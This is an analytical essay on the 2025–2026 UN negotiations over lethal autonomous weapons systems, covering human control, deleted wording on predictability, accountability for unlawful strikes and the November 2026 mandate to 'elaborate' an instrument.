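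### One munition in two areas: an invented example

A commander has a loitering munition that attacks anything matching the target profile of a tank. She orders it to attack any tank it finds, without choosing particular ones, so the munition falls within the characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

In the first case, the munition searches 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes. Footage from a few minutes earlier shows the commander an orchard with three tanks, a farmhouse at the far edge and one road. She can foresee that any strike will probably be in the orchard and estimate the danger to people in the farmhouse. A car might turn onto the road, but the situation is unlikely to change much in 20 minutes, and she can watch the whole area while the munition is in the air.

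In the second case, the same munition spends 10 hours searching 400 square kilometres that contain villages, a market and several roads. The commander may know where these are, but not which of them will be near the strike. During the search, a tank may move beside a clinic, its crew may try to surrender, or families may flee along a road that was empty at launch. The commander therefore cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage for a single expected attack.

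The risk of error also grows with search time, even if the error rate per vehicle stays the same. Suppose that the munition examines 12 civilian vehicles an hour and mistakes one in 200 for a tank, with each error independent of the others. In 20 minutes it examines 4 vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2 per cent. In 10 hours it examines 120, and the chance is about 45 per cent if it does not find a real tank first.

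The smaller area does not make the munition itself more predictable. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, argues that predictability is a technical feature of a system, and that the limits in time and space of what it calls "boxed autonomy" only help a commander reduce the harmful effects within the box. The software might still mistake a tractor for a tank in the orchard, but there are fewer tractors there and the commander knows what surrounds them.

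How much the commander could foresee depends on what is in the area as well as on its size. She could foresee more over 400 square kilometres of evacuated desert than over 4 square kilometres of a crowded city. In the inhabited area, the second order would probably violate the December rule on effects. It would also fall short of meaningful human control, because nobody could judge the attack when it happens. Under the US phrase, a government could argue that the decision to launch involved an appropriate level of judgement. Under the 2026 elements, it could argue that the commander exercised indirect control by setting the area, time and target profile. It would still have to show that the attack complied with IHL, which would be difficult if she knew so little about where the munition would strike.

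### The deletions of 4 September

The revision of 3 September still contained the disputed references to the predictability, reliability and traceability of the technology. In the United Nations transcript of that morning, In den Bosch says that some delegations did not think these were agreed terms of IHL or had a shared interpretation. He had therefore added an explanation of what they meant in this context, and he kept the paragraph because it was very important to many other delegations. The report that the group adopted the next evening did not include these references.

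Citing documents and three anonymous sources, the *Washington Post* reported on 26 September that US and Russian diplomats had removed this wording. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the report. The two delegations, each with about ten lawyers, worked through the text for about 15 hours in a closed session. They also removed the clause on ethical considerations and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Neither government answered the newspaper's request for comment. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had earlier quoted diplomatic sources who said that both countries were proposing late changes and deletions.

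Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba all said on the record that the wording had been removed, so its removal is not in doubt. It is less certain who removed it. Austria publicly mentioned only "a few delegations", and reports that the United States and Russia were responsible rely on unnamed sources, though two news organisations obtained similar accounts. Brazil's claim that the terms had been in every earlier version is wrong, because the December 2025 draft has none of them. Ireland said they were in the draft of 5 June 2026.

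Neither government has explained the deletions in public, but their statements suggest reasons. On 3 September the United States said that the text must state legal principles accurately and clearly distinguish them from anything else. No general rule of IHL explicitly requires a weapon to be "predictable". Russia wanted more work on new passages it had not had time to study, and it opposes additional restrictions in general. The ICRC responds to the legal point that the terms put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice, since a commander cannot direct a weapon whose behaviour she cannot foresee.

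The US Defense Department uses similar standards. Its 2020 AI principles include "traceable" and "reliable", and its 2023 directive applies them to autonomous weapons. Washington therefore probably objected to having these standards in an international text. Its own rules may also change. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and by late September the government had not published one, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

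The text still requires control and human judgement, but the deletions removed much of what would have helped an outsider check whether a state meets that requirement. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the *Washington Post* that the deletions could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, which goes too far as a description of the text.

### How governments read the agreed text

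The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had made "tremendous progress" on the human element. It said the elements explain why control and human judgement are necessary to comply with IHL, and how the two relate to each other and to "the measures that can support IHL compliance". In this wording, the measures are aids to compliance rather than separate duties. The United States also said the group needed more time to agree on when states should review modified systems.

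Russia accepts human control as an important means of complying with IHL, but wants states to decide its specific forms and methods. One government could then require an operator to watch each strike while another requires only that someone load a target profile before launch, and both could say they meet the requirement for human control.

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations transcript, 4 September). The ICRC does not ask for constant control either, but it disagrees about whether existing rules are specific enough. It welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement in the use of force, but told the preparatory meeting that the report recalls general rules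 without giving developers and users the operational guidance they need. It called this "a missed opportunity" and wanted negotiators to take up a prohibition of unpredictable autonomous weapons.

Austria also answered Russia in its statement to the same meeting, saying that humans must always remain in control and that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law.

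## Whether existing law is enough, and who answers for harm

Russia wants to let each state choose its own methods of human control, which fits its broader view that international humanitarian law (IHL) already regulates LAWS sufficiently. Few delegations dispute the premises of that view, but a majority wants new rules. The outcome of this debate will also affect who answers for an unlawful strike.

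### The argument that existing law is enough

The argument that existing law is enough starts from two points in the December 2025 draft of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems: international humanitarian law governs every weapon regardless of its technology, and it binds states and people rather than machines, so someone always has to comply. The argument also depends on armies already having the means to enforce the law. Legal review should keep out weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and the chain of command should prevent unlawful uses of the rest. If all this holds, a new prohibition would either repeat an existing duty or forbid lawful attacks.

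The United States accepts the argument but thinks the law needs explaining. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It preferred a non-binding document, which states could apply at once without ratification and revise as technology and military practice change. Russia wants only further discussion and sees less need for even a non-binding document.

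India's objection mainly concerns timing and the effect on technology. India's ambassador calls the 2026 elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting. He warns against stigmatizing new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and asks for more time to deliberate and to compare how states apply the elements at home.

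Türkiye's reading is the most restrictive. Before the group adopted its report on 4 September, Türkiye said that wherever the elements use "must", the word only reflects existing obligations and applies to each state "to the extent of that state's own obligations", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the sentences containing "must" reflect customary law. On this reading, the sentence on legal review requires a party to the protocol to carry out the full review under Article 36, but requires Türkiye only to meet the obligations it already has. The reading has some basis in the drafting, since the Chair, In den Bosch, had reworded several paragraphs the day before to reflect "varying national obligations" (United Nations transcript, 3 September). It also weakens the argument that existing law is sufficient,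 because if states have different duties, existing law may be enough in one country and not in another.

Legal review is the weakest part of the argument because nobody outside the state checks the result. The elements also leave open when a state must review a weapon again after changing it. The December draft included a new review for any modification that significantly affected how a system identifies, selects and engages targets. By September, both France and the United States listed the review of modified systems as an unresolved issue. This is a large omission because a software update can change what a munition recognises as a tank.

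Russia and the United States add that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. A munition that recognises its target in the last seconds of flight might hit a tank instead of the house beside it, and might need a smaller warhead. It would probably do less harm than unguided shelling, but not necessarily less than a drone whose pilot is watching the street, so the benefit to civilians depends on which weapon it replaces. This possible benefit is a good reason not to ban all LAWS, but supporters of the two-tier approach do not propose such a ban. It is a weak argument for permitting systems with unpredictable effects, since nobody can count on those to spare civilians.

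### The case for new rules

The duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how long a munition may search, over how large an area or for what kind of target. One army might limit the search to 20 minutes and another to 10 hours, and both could believe they were complying. Austria warned about this divergence. The ICRC therefore wants prohibitions and restrictions that are "additional and complementary to existing IHL". In a later working paper, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the ICRC said that the expert group had failed to agree on the substance of such rules and had only confirmed general principles.

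The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a precedent. States adopted it before armies had used the lasers, even though IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Soldiers in states that accept the ban no longer have to work out whether the general rule covers blinding lasers.

However, not every party to the CCW has joined the laser protocol, which had 111 members by May 2026. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that all states with advanced technology should take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position, arguing that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. This is a serious objection to a treaty that only willing states join, but it does not show that existing law is clear enough.

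The ethical objection is separate because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, but critics object that a machine should not kill a person because sensor readings match a profile, when no human has decided that this person should die. Defenders can reply that artillery also kills people the gunner never sees. The gunner still chooses the place to shell, however, while an autonomous weapon may choose among the people in it. Whether that difference justifies a ban is a moral question that better accuracy cannot settle. The elements do not address that question, because the expert group removed the reference to ethical considerations from them.

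### The ICRC's two additions

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed two provisions, one of which would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the CCW's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A sensor might detect a man with a rifle but not that he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when it detects a person could hardly meet that standard.

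Governments that want these weapons can answer that enemy infantry are lawful targets, and that a unit defending an isolated post at night may have good reason to automate its guns. They can also argue that the ban would protect a soldier on foot but not a tank crew, who can be killed too. The ICRC's concern about surrender and injury explains part of this distinction, because a tank can be identified as military by its shape much more reliably than a person can. It does not explain all of it, because a tank crew can also surrender.

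The other provision would restrict LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status quickly. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction. The December version used the looser term "military objects" and did not specify whether it covered a civilian truck carrying ammunition.

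An army could object that the restriction favours enemies who fight from pickup trucks and apartment blocks. It could still attack these, but only if people chose each target or the weapon was otherwise outside the category of LAWS. The restriction reduces the risk of error but does not remove it. Some armoured ambulances look much like troop carriers, and children may be playing in a tank that the enemy has abandoned.

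### The civilian bus

The ICRC illustrates the problem with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. Suppose a commander learns at noon that the enemy is moving soldiers in buses of a certain model, and she launches a loitering munition with that model as its target profile. At one o'clock a bus drops off its soldiers and resumes its normal route. At two the munition destroys the bus and kills the passengers.

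The munition selected its target from a class of vehicles, so it is a LAWS. It might have been one even if she had sent it after that particular bus, because the munition determined when to attack. The adopted characterization, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, excludes weapons when people determine both the specific target and the timing of the attack.

Her state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces. Someone has to show that those acts breached IHL, but not that she meant to kill civilians. If she could have foreseen that buses return to their routes, and she let the munition search for two hours with no means of checking, she probably failed to take feasible precautions. If she had limited the search to ten minutes and the bus had changed its use in the eighth minute, she might have made a reasonable mistake, and then neither she nor her state would have broken the law. Even if there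 was a breach, the victims' families may find no court to hear them, because foreign courts usually grant states immunity and international courts need a state's consent.

Criminal liability requires more. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking civilians is a war crime. The commander meant to hit soldiers, so her mistake would probably protect her from conviction. But in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough. Under that standard, a prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians might be on board and took the risk. The case would be much simpler if she had watched them get on and decided not to call the munition off.

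A commander's superior is liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so if the commander committed none either, the superior cannot be charged under this rule. He might still be charged if he took part in the decision himself.

The developer would be even harder to hold responsible. The software correctly recognised the model of bus, and it was not required to identify who was inside. If the developer had falsely assured the army that the software could tell soldiers from civilians, it might face a civil claim or a charge of fraud. To convict an engineer of assisting a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove both the crime and the engineer's knowledge of it. Investigators might also struggle to examine the software. In its statement on the elements, Türkiye said that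 nothing in them requires states to share source code or training data.

Criminal law can therefore leave an accountability gap, in which the state has acted unlawfully but no individual has committed a crime. The same gap can arise when a pilot bombs the bus on the basis of old intelligence. Autonomy makes the gap more likely because it lengthens the time between the human decision and the strike and divides the relevant knowledge among more people.

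The usual reply is that whoever deploys a weapon is answerable for what it does, so a commander who cannot foresee what a munition will hit is at fault for launching it. This is persuasive for state responsibility and military discipline, neither of which requires proof that she intended the result. But a war crimes court may require intent, which this kind of fault does not establish, although a state could make reckless use of LAWS an offence in its own law. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is too strong for states, which remain responsible either way, but it is largely right for individuals, because people who control an attack usually know more about it.

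The ICRC's proposed rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would simplify the bus case. The commander would have broken the rule at noon by loading the profile of a civilian vehicle, whatever happened afterwards. Investigators could prove this from the munition's settings without having to establish what she believed at two o'clock.

### Accountability in the texts of 2025 and 2026

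The December 2025 draft had five paragraphs on accountability. Under the draft, states, parties to conflict and individuals remained responsible for their decisions about LAWS throughout a weapon's life, because they could not transfer responsibility to machines. States had to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible human chain of command, and were to provide understandable controls, guidance and training. They also had to prevent and suppress violations and maintain effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents.

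The 2026 elements keep the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Italy said they also contain measures to safeguard human responsibility and accountability. But the more demanding duties became weaker. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on 3 September that he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That description best fits the duty to investigate incidents. In the bus case, this duty matters more than the general principle, because without an investigation people outside the army may never learn what the commander knew.

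At the preparatory meeting, France said experts still needed to work on how to implement accountability in practice, as well as on modified systems, mission parameters and testing. All four affect whether investigators could establish why a weapon struck a particular target.

On 3 September, In den Bosch also deleted a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, but they could keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of buyers diverting weapons to others. Without the paragraph, the elements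 deal much more with the army that uses a weapon than with the state that builds and sells it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The governments brought these disagreements to the November 2026 Review Conference as rival proposals for the group's next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable, which was to negotiate a protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They argued that negotiators could deal with the remaining issues without another round of discussion. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for LAWS, proposed a two-year mandate for a protocol. The United States wanted five years to produce a non-binding document.

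| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029; report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Britain, France and Germany held views between these positions but differed among themselves. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, France and Germany had joined a statement by 42 states that the draft elements were ready for negotiation, and Britain had not. In September 2026, France said that it could support a negotiating mandate but would work towards any mandate that commanded consensus. Britain had not committed itself on the legal form. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but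 was open to combining binding and political commitments, an idea that came up again late in the conference.

The conference opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. It appeared in a publication of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. Løvold reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Delegates also returned to the dispute over whether existing law is sufficient, arguing about whether the instrument should clarify and codify that law or add new rules where necessary.

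During Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

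Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) supports the main points of Løvold's account, that diplomats spent hours overnight on a few words, Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, and the meeting ended after four on Saturday morning, 21 November. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules within a short timeframe. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms the word "elaborate". The final document records that the parties could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but does not name who objected. Løvold is the only source for the exact sequence of drafts and for the hallway report that Russia's delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

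The adopted mandate, as Løvold quotes it, is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". His description of the instrument as having "no clear content" is an exaggeration. According to 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted text on the UN disarmament office's website, the instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of IHL apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Løvold's claim that the United States got what it sought is also only partly right, because the US had asked for an explicitly non-binding document and three more years.

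The conference also endorsed the September elements. Under its previous mandate, the group had to produce only elements of an instrument, but it must now draft the instrument itself. It will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 and report to the parties in 2028. In its report, the group must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Because the group adopts its report by consensus, Russia or the United States could block a recommendation for a protocol, and any supporter of a treaty could block a recommendation for voluntary guidelines.
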